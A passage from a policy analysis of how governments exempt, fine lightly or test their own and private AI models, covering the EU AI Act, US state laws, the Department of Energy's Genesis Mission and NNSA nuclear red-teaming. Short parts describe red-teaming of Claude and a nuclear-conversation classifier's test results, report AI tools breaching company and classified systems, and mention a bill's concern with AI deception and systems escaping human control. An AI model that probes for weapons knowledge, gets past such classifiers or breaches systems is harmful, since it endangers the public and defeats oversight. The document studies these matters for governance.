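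The treaty argument is more difficult. Cheverton writes that the AI Act "could never" apply directly to military uses, because the EU lacks authority over defense. Constantino and van der Linden disagree with Cheverton about how much the treaty demands. They cite *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about governments requiring telecoms companies to store customers' data. The EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by invoking national security. Vogiatzoglou adds that the Court left only purely governmental activity outside EU law, whereas Article 2(3) also exempts private contractors, which would make the exemption broader than the Court allows.

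The critics are probably right that the treaty did not require so broad a clause, but that does not make the clause invalid. In the telecoms case, governments were trying to get around an EU law that already bound the companies. With the AI Act, EU lawmakers chose not to regulate military systems, and nothing in the telecoms case obliges them to. Prabu and Wisniak (2026) favor strict limits, but their paper, *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, leaves open whether rulings about electronic communications extend to AI.

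The Court may matter more in deciding what counts as national security. It has defined the term as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for instance against terrorism. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU law defines public security, which the Act covers, in nearly the same words. The Court considers threats to national security more serious, and present or foreseeable, while threats to public security are general and permanent. A developer can hardly apply that test years before anyone uses the product. But eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly, which would help keep police systems inside the Act.

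Governments have already cited national security to withhold information about welfare software. In 2018 the Spanish group Civio asked for the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The government refused on national-security grounds, and Spain's Supreme Court did not order disclosure until 2025. Serbia gave the same reason for withholding a welfare algorithm from its own equality commissioner. Both disputes concern access to information, and neither government was relying on Article 2(3). Still, they are evidence that officials will call a welfare program a security matter when it suits them, and the Spanish case is also evidence that a court can overrule them, though it may take years.

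Defenders of the exemption say other laws fill the gap. Dutch intelligence law, for example, requires the secret services to attend to the quality of their data and algorithms. Constantino and van der Linden accept that the Dutch law may resemble the AI Act's requirements for human oversight and accuracy, but they doubt that every member state is as careful. Data protection law still applies in many cases where private companies collected the data. The Geneva Conventions bind armies whatever software they use, although tribunals enforce them years late, if at all.

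These laws concern how a state treats the people it watches or fights, not whether a model is safe to have. An army could fully obey the Geneva Conventions and still own a model that would help anyone who stole it attack a power grid.

The EU also pays for some of the systems it has exempted. Its European Defence Fund supports FaRADAI, an €18 million project on military AI, and EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project on cyber defense. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that". No EU institution tracks what happens to the systems after the projects end.

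Vogiatzoglou thinks the exemption may matter less in practice than its critics fear. Security agencies often buy from companies that also sell to the police. These companies would have to build a separate product to benefit from the exemption, and many will find it cheaper to make one product that complies. Suppliers can also impose their own limits. Anthropic, for example, resisted pressure from the Pentagon to remove safeguards against the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Neither check applies when a ministry trains its own military model, because it has no civilian customers and no outside supplier.

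## Lighter duties and weaker enforcement for public bodies

A public body can avoid AI regulation without calling its model a security project. Some laws do not cover public bodies, and others give them lighter duties or smaller fines. Even where a law treats everyone alike, regulators may enforce it less strictly against a public body than against a company. Legislators can amend a law to close a gap, but weak enforcement is harder to fix because it depends on what officials stand to gain or lose by punishing another part of the government.

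### Research and open models in the EU

The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Both exclusions remain in the July 2026 version of the Act, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces.

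Both exclusions apply regardless of who owns the developer, so a company's laboratory can use them too. Public institutes probably benefit more, because more of their work never becomes a product. Suppose a university trains a model on a public supercomputer, and only its own scientists use the model, solely to study proteins. The university has no duties under the Act, however much computing power it used. If it later gives the model to a hospital to sort patients, research is no longer the sole purpose and the Act applies.

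It is less clear whether the model duties apply if the university publishes the model alongside a paper, since a free upload may not count as the commercial activity that triggers them. Researchers must still follow recognized ethical standards and other EU law, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But ethical standards for research do not replace a safety test, and anyone could download the model.

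Article 53(2) gives lighter duties to providers of open models. A provider that publishes its model's parameters and architecture under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model does not have to prepare technical documentation or give information to companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and the exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

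Many national models are open because governments want local companies to build on them. ALIA-40b, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center released in 2025 with Spanish government funding, appears to qualify for the exception, as would an open model from a private company such as Mistral. The exception has a sensible basis, since outsiders can test an open model themselves. But they can't tell from the parameters what the developer removed from the training data, and nobody can recall the copies if a test finds a problem.

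### The largest fine for the same breach

The Act's fines, unlike its research exclusions, depend on whether the offender is public. Article 99(8), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, lets each member state decide to what extent its regulators may fine public authorities. EU data protection law has a similar clause, which governments have used differently. Germany and Spain generally do not fine public authorities for data protection breaches, Ireland caps such fines at €1 million for bodies that do not compete with companies, and Italy's regulator often fines town councils.

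Article 100 sets separate limits on fines for the EU's own institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent EU authority, can fine them up to €1.5 million for a banned practice and €750,000 for other breaches. Those limits are low, but much higher than the €25,000 or €50,000 per infringement in the EDPS's *Administrative Fines and Sanctions under Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2019), which covers data protection breaches by the same institutions.

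Suppose a company with a turnover of €2 billion and an EU agency each use a system that scores people's trustworthiness and denies them unrelated services, a practice the Act bans. According to SpringLex's *Article 99 Penalties*, the general maximum fine is €35 million or, for an "undertaking" (roughly, a body engaged in economic activity), 7% of worldwide turnover if that is more. The company could therefore be fined up to €140 million, about 93 times the EU agency's maximum.

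| Breach | Company | Institute, where the state allows full fines | Institute, where the state allows none | EU agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €140 million | €35 million | Nothing | €1.5 million |
| High-risk duties (from December 2027) | €60 million | €15 million | Nothing | €750,000 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | €60 million | €15 million | €15 million | Unclear |

Much of this gap depends on the company's size. A small company faces whichever of the two ceilings is lower, so one with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €700,000 for a banned practice, less than half the EU agency's limit. But some EU agencies are large. Frontex, the border agency, has a budget of roughly €1 billion a year, so the €1.5 million limit is about 0.15% of its annual budget.

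A member state cannot exempt its own institute from fines for general-purpose models, because the Commission fines providers of those models directly, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover (Hogan Lovells, *Supervision and enforcement*, 2024). The last cell is unclear because Article 100 mentions only AI systems. If the Commission trained and released a model, it would be both the provider and the body that fines providers.

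The omnibus may have further narrowed the states' choice for the systems it placed under the AI Office. The new Article 75c, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), applies paragraphs 3 to 7 of Article 99 to those systems but omits paragraph 8, which lets states exempt public authorities from fines. On a plain reading, the Office could fine a German research institute for a chatbot built on the institute's own model, even if Germany exempted the institute from national fines. That would be an advantage of moving supervision to Brussels, and would partly offset the loss of the duty of independence that binds national authorities.

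### Public universities in California and New York

California and New York have frontier AI laws that apply to a "person" who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties begin when the developer and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. The University of California would exceed that revenue threshold, since it takes in tens of billions of dollars a year. It is not covered for now because university research projects use far less computing than the laws' threshold.

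The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) neither defines "person" nor exempts universities, which leaves it unclear whether public universities are covered. In 2006 the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's false claims law, and the University of California could make a similar argument. It could also point to its considerable autonomy under the state constitution. A private university such as Stanford could make neither argument. The statute also calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, preferably at the University of California. If a professor trained a frontier model on that cluster, California would have paid for the computers and would also have to decide whether the safety rules applied.

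New York is more explicit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* ends its list of "persons" with "any other nongovernmental organization", which strongly implies that government bodies do not count. It also exempts Empire AI, a partly state-funded research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California has no such exemption for academic institutions.

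The Empire AI exemption is a small but clear case of a state excusing a project it pays for. It covers the consortium whether or not the work is academic research, while universities lose their exemption if they start selling a model. The consortium's exemption is unlikely to matter much soon because of the law's computing threshold. When the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, a large company that fails to report a serious incident will risk a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. California's limit is $1 million per violation.

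### Federal laboratories and state law

Both state laws defer to the federal government. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude its lawful activities, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The Constitution would probably have protected federal bodies anyway. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819, the Supreme Court has held that states cannot tax or control federal operations, because federal law is supreme. A state needs clear permission from Congress to regulate federal bodies, so in *Hancock v. Train* (1976) the Court ruled that Kentucky could not make federal facilities obtain state air-pollution permits, even though Congress had told those facilities to meet state pollution standards.

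The national laboratories complicate this because universities and companies run most of them under contract. Lawrence Livermore in California and Brookhaven in New York both have operators that might count as "persons". But in *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court said that a federally owned facility doing federal work is shielded from direct state regulation, even when a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly allows the regulation. California therefore probably could not fine Livermore's operator over a model trained there for the Department of Energy. A company that trains a model in its own data center and sells it to the government has much less protection.

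### Public and private polluters

Environmental law lets researchers study enforcement separately from the rules themselves, because a city-owned power plant in the United States has to meet much the same standards as a private one. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared public and private facilities under two federal laws. For the Clean Air Act, it used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, about 89% of which were government-owned.

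They estimated how much public ownership changed the odds that a facility broke the rules, and the odds that a violator was punished. Their models controlled for past violations, local income and poverty, differences between states and years, and features of the facility, such as whether a plant was a major source of pollution or a utility drew on groundwater.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
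|---|---|---|
| Plant or hospital breaks air-pollution rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Plant or hospital is a high-priority violator | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water utility's health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utility's monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Plant or hospital in violation receives any sanction | 1% less likely | No |
| Plant or hospital in violation receives a fine | 20% less likely | Yes |
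| Water utility in violation faces formal action | 3% less likely | No |

The 20% rise in high-priority violations amounts to only about one percentage point, because about 5% of the plants and hospitals were in that category in a typical year. When the researchers widened the air-pollution analysis to every type of large facility, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant. They attributed this to the great variety of facilities in the wider sample.

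The evidence of lenient enforcement is weaker than the evidence of poor compliance. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said that when public facilities break the rules, "the government is less likely to come down hard on them". Only the result for fines clearly supports this. The two researchers argue that statistical significance matters less here because their data cover nearly every facility, but chance still affects which facilities get caught and punished in a given year.

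#### Why public bodies might comply less

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern with a comparison of costs. In symbols, an organization complies when

D + P < q × F + M

where D is the direct cost of complying, P the political cost of finding the money, q the chance of a penalty that survives an appeal, F the cost of the penalty, and M the business the organization would lose by breaking the rules. They assume that D and F are the same for public and private bodies. P is higher for a city that must persuade voters to accept dearer water. M is lower because residents can't easily switch to another water company. And q is lower because public bodies have allies in politics, which also discourages regulators from punishing them in the first place.

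The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, used such allies to finish the Tellico Dam. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the project under the Endangered Species Act to protect a fish called the snail darter. The next year Congress exempted the dam from the act.

#### Other evidence

A study by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec (2008) found little overall difference between public and private water systems. Public systems broke health limits somewhat more often, while private ones were somewhat worse at monitoring and reporting. Konisky and Teodoro reply that these results are broadly consistent with theirs given the differences in method, but the two studies still seem to disagree about monitoring. In 2018 Maura Allaire and colleagues examined health violations at 17,900 water systems from 1982 to 2015 and found that private ownership was associated with better compliance. They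 did not study punishment, so their work supports only Konisky and Teodoro's claim about compliance.

Since 2022, Britain's data protection regulator has had an open policy of fining public bodies less. In 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland accidentally published the names of all its officers and staff, some of whom dissident republicans might try to kill. The regulator fined it £750,000 and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without the policy. The policy therefore cut the fine by about 87%, but the public could see the reduction and debate it.

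### When one federal agency breaks another's rules

Very few of the facilities in the American study were federal. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants, and the federal government owned 15. The study therefore mostly compares how federal and state regulators treat cities and companies. The conflict is sharper when a government regulates its own facilities.

American courts hear only real disputes between opposing parties. If the Environmental Protection Agency sued the Army, the president would be in charge of both sides and the Justice Department would normally represent both. Courts have made exceptions, as in 1949, when the Supreme Court let the government challenge a decision by the Interstate Commerce Commission, partly because the government's real opponents were private railroads. But agencies usually settle their differences inside the executive branch. A 1979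 executive order tells agencies whose heads the president can fire at will to take legal disputes with each other to the attorney general before going to court. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, that description probably fits nearly every federal regulator.

States have tried to fill gaps in enforcement against federal agencies. In 1986 Ohio sued the Department of Energy over pollution from Fernald, a federal uranium plant near Cincinnati. The department accepted that a court could order it to obey the law and fine it for defying the order, but denied that it owed fines for past violations. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992) the Supreme Court agreed, six to three. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the government without its consent, and the Court found that Congress had not clearly consented to such fines under either the hazardous-waste law or the Clean Water Act. A federal plant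 that broke either law therefore owed no fine for polluting before a court ordered it to stop.

Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act less than six months later. The act let states fine federal facilities for past violations of hazardous-waste law. It also let the EPA take administrative action against another federal agency as it would against a company, although the agency may first confer with the EPA's head. The Department of Energy was exempt for three years from some penalties for waste that was both radioactive and hazardous, which it had few ways of treating. Congress did not change the Clean Water Act, so the Court's ruling still protects federal facilities from fines for past violations of that law.

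No similar statute covers AI. If Congress created an AI regulator without giving it express power over federal agencies, and the regulator found a serious flaw in a federal model, it could take the complaint only to the attorney general or the White House.

### From pollution to AI

Konisky wrote that the framework should also apply to privacy, health, labor and workplace discrimination. Some of it applies well to AI. A ministry that owns a national model has allies in the cabinet, and a regulator cannot credibly threaten to close the ministry. AI rules also give a lenient official more room, because the regulator has to judge whether a developer's tests were adequate instead of checking a measurement against a fixed limit, such as the one for lead in drinking water.

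Other parts of the comparison between water utilities and AI are weaker. Many public water utilities are short of money and cannot turn away customers, which may explain some of their violations even if regulators do not favor them. These explanations apply less to a prestigious national AI program. Shutting off a city's water would also cause an emergency, whereas people who lose access to a national chatbot can usually use another one. An order to withdraw a model is therefore a more realistic threat than an order to close a waterworks, at least until hospitals or tax offices depend on the model.

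The finding that public hospitals were 20% less likely to be fined makes it more plausible that regulators will be lenient with public AI developers, but the 20% figure probably does not apply to those developers. The study compares thousands of routine violations, whereas an AI regulator may handle only a few important cases in a decade.

### Does fining a public body only move public money?

The usual argument for fining public bodies less is that taxpayers end up paying the fines. When a regulator fines a public hospital, the hospital may have less to spend on patients, including those harmed by the violation. John Edwards, Britain's information commissioner, has defended his office's policy with this argument. Under Article 100 of the EU's AI Act, fines on EU institutions go into the EU's general budget, which also funds most of those institutions. The fines must not affect the institution's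 effective operation.

A fine paid from the AI program's own budget still matters to the minister, because it leaves less for chips or staff even if the treasury gets the money back. It also gives parliament and the press a figure to ask about. The effect disappears if the finance ministry quietly makes up the loss. When Ohio fines a federal plant, the money leaves the federal government altogether, which may be why federal agencies resisted such fines so strongly.

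Fines on companies also hurt people who did nothing wrong, since shareholders and sometimes customers pay. The stronger argument against fining public bodies is that the same fine changes their behavior less, because they have no share price to protect and often cannot go bankrupt. That is a reason to rely more on other sanctions, such as orders to withdraw a model, but a poor reason to remove fines without replacing them.

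Individual officials can also face punishment. In 1989 a federal jury convicted three civilian managers at Aberdeen Proving Ground, an Army base in Maryland, of mishandling hazardous waste from chemical weapons research. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 1990 and rejected the managers' claim that federal employment made them immune. The Justice Department could hardly have sued the Army, but it could prosecute the people who ran the laboratory. But criminal law requires proof of personal guilt, so it would seldom apply to a team that followed its ministry's instructions and released a model after too few tests.

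## The US Department of Energy as builder and classified evaluator

The US Department of Energy builds AI models for science and nuclear weapons work, and it also tests private companies' models for nuclear dangers. It only evaluates the companies' models and cannot order a company to withdraw one. The detailed results are secret, so outsiders must judge the arrangement mainly by who does the work and who pays for it.

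### What the Genesis Mission builds

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, with the aim of doubling the productivity of American science within a decade. Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, directs it. By its first anniversary, the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). A $293 million call for proposals in March drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Among the chosen projects, Brookhaven National Laboratory leads one meant to simulate up to a billion power grid scenarios in a day, and Idaho National Laboratory leads one on using AI to design, license and run nuclear plants. The department has also opened Lux, the mission's first supercomputer.

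Companies supply much of the rest. In October 2026, 11 of them committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, the program's hub for private partners (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, promised a total of about $700 million. The $2.4 billion is about eight times the funding in the March call for proposals, although credits for a company's own products cost it less than their face value.

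Genesis also competes for money inside the department. Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

#### Scientific models and borrowed frontier models

Most models the department trains itself are scientific. Many are surrogates, which learn to imitate slow physics simulations and give similar answers much faster. For general reasoning, the department relies on American companies. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, describes AI agents that run on the companies' frontier models. It also describes frontier models that the department has tuned for its own use, after companies did the expensive initial training.

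The Department of Energy may soon have the hardware to train a frontier model itself. In October 2025 the department and Nvidia announced Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. If each chip sustained 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the machine would pass 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, in about eight days. The department would still need staff and data, and companies have most of the people who know how to train these models.

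A scientific model can be dangerous without being a frontier model. One Genesis team is building foundation models of biological systems, and a model that helps to design useful proteins might also help to design harmful ones. A frontier model tuned on weapons data could contain more information about nuclear weapons than any model on the market, even if it were worse at everything else. *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025) lists a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which the department launched in August 2026. The department will not be able to recall any model whose parameters it publishes.

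Genesis has a team for "self-improving models", which works on software that detects when a model's predictions no longer fit new experimental data and starts retraining it. This is routine maintenance, far from an AI that designs its own successor. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has also sought partners to develop "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". NNSA's version may be similar, but its request covered classified development, so outsiders will probably not find out.

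### Who tests the department's own models

The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon) supports the teams that build Genesis models. Its members include all 17 of the department's national laboratories, along with companies and universities. Stefan Wild of Lawrence Berkeley leads its evaluation team, and Nathan Hodas of Pacific Northwest leads its safety and security team. According to the Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026), Wild and Hodas also jointly lead the mission's "crosscutting AI dev team", which includes both teams, so they are in charge of development as well as testing.

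The safety team has designed AI agents that a model team can run on its own laptop, or automatically whenever its code changes. One agent compiles a dossier on the model, including its purpose and training method. Others use the dossier to attack the model, defend it, estimate how uncertain its answers are and explain how it reached them. The model team then gets a report with suggested actions. The evaluation team separately builds benchmarks and a leaderboard similar to public ones, and human experts review some of the results.

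This is a sensible way to work for a model that predicts how plasma behaves in a fusion reactor. The main danger is a wrong answer, which experiments will usually expose, and the physicists who built the model are most likely to notice. They also seem to want the help, since five model teams listed adversarial testing among their top research needs. Some projects will also face an outside regulator later. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must still license a private reactor designed with a Genesis model, regardless of ModCon's evaluation.

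In-house testing is less reassuring for a biology model, because the danger is that someone else will misuse it, and an experiment won't reveal that. No federal law requires an outside body to approve such a model before the department uses or publishes it. The White House's rules on testing high-impact AI cover how agencies use it and exclude national security systems, a category that would cover much of NNSA's work.

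### Testing commercial models for nuclear risk

According to its page *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE*, the department, through NNSA, leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. It also coordinates government-wide assessments of chemical, biological and other threats.

The work began in April 2024 with Anthropic's Claude models. NNSA staff spent about a year probing, or "red teaming", them in a secure environment to find out whether the models would reveal sensitive knowledge about nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) quoted Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA counterterrorism official, as saying the agency was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation".

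#### The authority for the tests

Companies take part voluntarily. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden directed the department to develop the ability to test models for these risks, but the memorandum binds agencies, not companies. The department could probably continue testing even if the memorandum has lapsed, since NNSA has a general duty to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and companies can ask for its help. If a company stopped asking, the department would have to buy access like any other customer or persuade another agency to use its powers.

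The department also belongs to TRAINS, a taskforce on testing AI for national security that the Commerce Department's testing center chairs. Ten of the national laboratories and the National Security Agency (NSA) were founding members. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

#### What the public can learn from the results

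The most detailed public result concerns a classifier, a program that Anthropic built to label conversations about nuclear technology as harmless or concerning. Anthropic based it on a list of signs that such a conversation might be dangerous, which NNSA wrote at a classification level that it could share with the company. To test the classifier, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA's examples, and NNSA checked the labels. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2% of the time overall.

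If the classifier's only errors were missing 5.2% of the concerning prompts, an overall error rate of 3.8% means that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning (3.8 ÷ 5.2). Real traffic is almost entirely harmless, so false alarms matter far more there than they did in the test. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of them. Anthropic found that the classifier, once in use, wrongly flagged discussions of news from the Middle East. A second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who had not known it was running.

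The public can't learn from any of this how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons. In Claude Opus 4's 2025 system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), Anthropic wrote that it did not publish NNSA's results and that NNSA gave it only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, covers radiological and nuclear risks in less than a page and biological risks in about twelve. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, lists chemical and biological tests but no nuclear section. NNSA may well have tested those models too, but outsiders can't tell. That is a weakness in itself, because these were the most capable models the company had trained.

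### Where the roles overlap

ModCon includes every national laboratory, so all ten laboratories that joined the testing taskforce belong to it. One division of a laboratory may therefore be building a version of a company's model while another tests the original.

The companies whose models the government tests are also the department's donors and suppliers, and money and services flow in both directions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all contribute to the Genesis consortium. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for the three laboratories that work on nuclear weapons. Large teams applying for Genesis grants needed an industry partner, and Wilkinson found that companies outnumbered universities and national laboratories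 in the first 278 team awards.

These ties probably do little damage on nuclear risk. The donations mainly benefit the science side of the department, under Gil. NNSA has its own under secretary, and the two sides share only the department's top leaders. NNSA also has a strong interest in being strict, because the public would blame it if a chatbot revealed the weapons secrets it is responsible for protecting, and free computing would not make up for that. It is more likely to be too secretive or too cautious than too lenient.

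The ties would matter more if the department judged other dangers, such as models deceiving their users, because nobody at NNSA would take the blame for missing them. A finding against OpenAI could also delay the laboratories' work with its models, which would immediately affect Genesis managers.

The overlap is worst for the department's own models. A commercial model fails NNSA's test if it reveals weapons knowledge, but a model that NNSA has tuned for weapons designers is supposed to have that knowledge. Its safety depends on whether a spy could steal it, whether an insider could misuse it and whether its engineering advice is right. If an honest evaluator concluded that the laboratory should keep such a model off its network for six months, they would have to ask their own employer to delay a project that the president has promised to speed up.

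### The case for using the laboratories

The department's defenders can fairly argue that nobody else could test models for nuclear risk. A model can describe a bomb confidently and get the physics wrong, so a tester needs to know which answers would work. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment anyone creates it, even someone who never had access to government secrets. A private tester who wrote an answer key might therefore break the law by sharing it. Anthropic said it went to NNSA because this information is sensitive.

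The department's computers are a weaker reason to give it this role. Training a frontier model takes an enormous machine, but most testing consists of running the model and reading its answers, which takes far less computing power. A tester handling classified material needs a secure cluster with perhaps a few dozen advanced chips, which is expensive but within another agency's means. Automated attacks on a model and retraining it to bring out hidden abilities take more computing power, but usually much less than the original training.

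Builders also tend to be good testers because they know how models fail, and a separate agency would have trouble hiring people with the same experience. But the testers don't have to work for the same managers as the builders. One laboratory could test what another had built, much as Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's weapon designs. Or an outside body could borrow weapons scientists who have the right clearances, and decide for itself what to do with their findings.

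The case for having the laboratories evaluate commercial models for nuclear risk is therefore strong. It is much weaker for dangers that involve no weapons secrets, and it does not justify making the department the only judge of its own models.

### S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

A Senate bill would greatly expand the department's role. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. It has not become law. The bill would give the secretary of energy 90 days to set up an evaluation program, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

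The program would cover AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The secretary could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data and parameters. A developer that refused could not release the system, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day with no maximum. At the minimum rate, refusing for a year would cost $365 million, or about 0.03% of OpenAI's valuation in November 2026. For a company of that size, the ban on release would be a much stronger deterrent than the minimum fine.

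The bill would require developers to undergo testing, but a company that cooperated fully could release its model even if the tests went badly, because the ban applies only to those who fail to take part or to provide what the secretary asks for. The department would gain compulsory access but remain an evaluator. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including any licensing requirements, and update the plan every year.

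The tests would go well beyond nuclear weapons, estimating the chance of a "loss-of-control scenario", deception by an AI system, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious harm to civil liberties, competition and labor markets. The laboratories' classified knowledge is of little use in assessing most of these risks.

#### Nationalization

The program would also have to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill roughly defines superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that get around human control. Congress would have to pass another law to nationalize anything.

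The Department of Energy's evaluators would have an unusual conflict of interest in advising Congress on whether the government should take over a frontier developer. The department already has the laboratories, computers and security clearances, so it would be an obvious place to put the developer and could grow enormously as a result. That could bias its evaluators toward alarm, whereas a regulator that owns shares in a developer is usually biased toward leniency. The evaluators might also be right about the danger, and Congress would have few other experts to ask.

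The power to demand parameters and code would give the department some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world while it builds its own models with some of their owners' competitors. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization, but the bill sets no rules on who inside the department could use the material or how to protect it from theft.

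#### Would it cover the department's own models?

The bill probably would not apply to the Department of Energy's own models. It covers a "person" that builds or substantially modifies an advanced AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court confirmed its usual presumption that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government. A model that the department used only for its own research would also be unlikely to meet the commerce requirement.

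The universities and companies that run the national laboratories are persons, so the bill could arguably apply to them. If Argonne's operator tuned a company's frontier model that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and released the result publicly, it would arguably have modified an advanced system for use in commerce, even though the tuning itself took very little computing. Even if the bill applied, the department would be testing a model it had paid for and deciding whether its own contractor had cooperated.

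The program would have to arrange independent third-party assessments and blind evaluations "to the extent feasible", and both would help with the conflict of interest. Testers in a blind evaluation don't know whose model they have, which would make it harder to favor a donor unless they recognized the model's style. Congress could strengthen the bill considerably by adding a sentence that applied it to federal agencies and required somebody outside the department to test the department's models.

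### The NSA and the June 2026 order

President Trump took a different approach from the senators in his order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order bars any reading that would create a license requirement, but ten days later the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models.

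The order does not name the Department of Energy, which could join only under a general phrase about coordinating with other agencies. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Department when they design the process, but the NSA's director need not consult it about a particular model. Energy's omission is understandable, since the order concerns hacking and not nuclear weapons, but it leaves NNSA's nuclear tests with no clear place in the main federal system for examining new models.

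The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, also runs US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, so he has his own interest in powerful hacking tools. In June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to Rudd, one such tool had needed only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems". A US official later said Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in classified systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The NSA declined to comment.

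This work is useful because defenders need to find such holes before an enemy does. But outsiders cannot judge the government's conclusions. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at these tasks, and the public cannot compare that view with the NSA's measurements.

The administration finished the details of the voluntary hacking tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Developers sometimes disclose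 more than the government does. For example, OpenAI has said publicly that it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were.

### CAISSI stops publishing

The Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), doesn't build models. It used to release public reports on how safely some models performed. By August 2026 it had stopped publishing them, and members of Congress were asking why.

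In November, an Associated Press investigation, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that officials at the center had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The claim comes from two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. Critics told the AP that politics could influence the center's findings, or that officials might soften them to please the technology industry. Others thought being close to the president might bring the center more attention and money.

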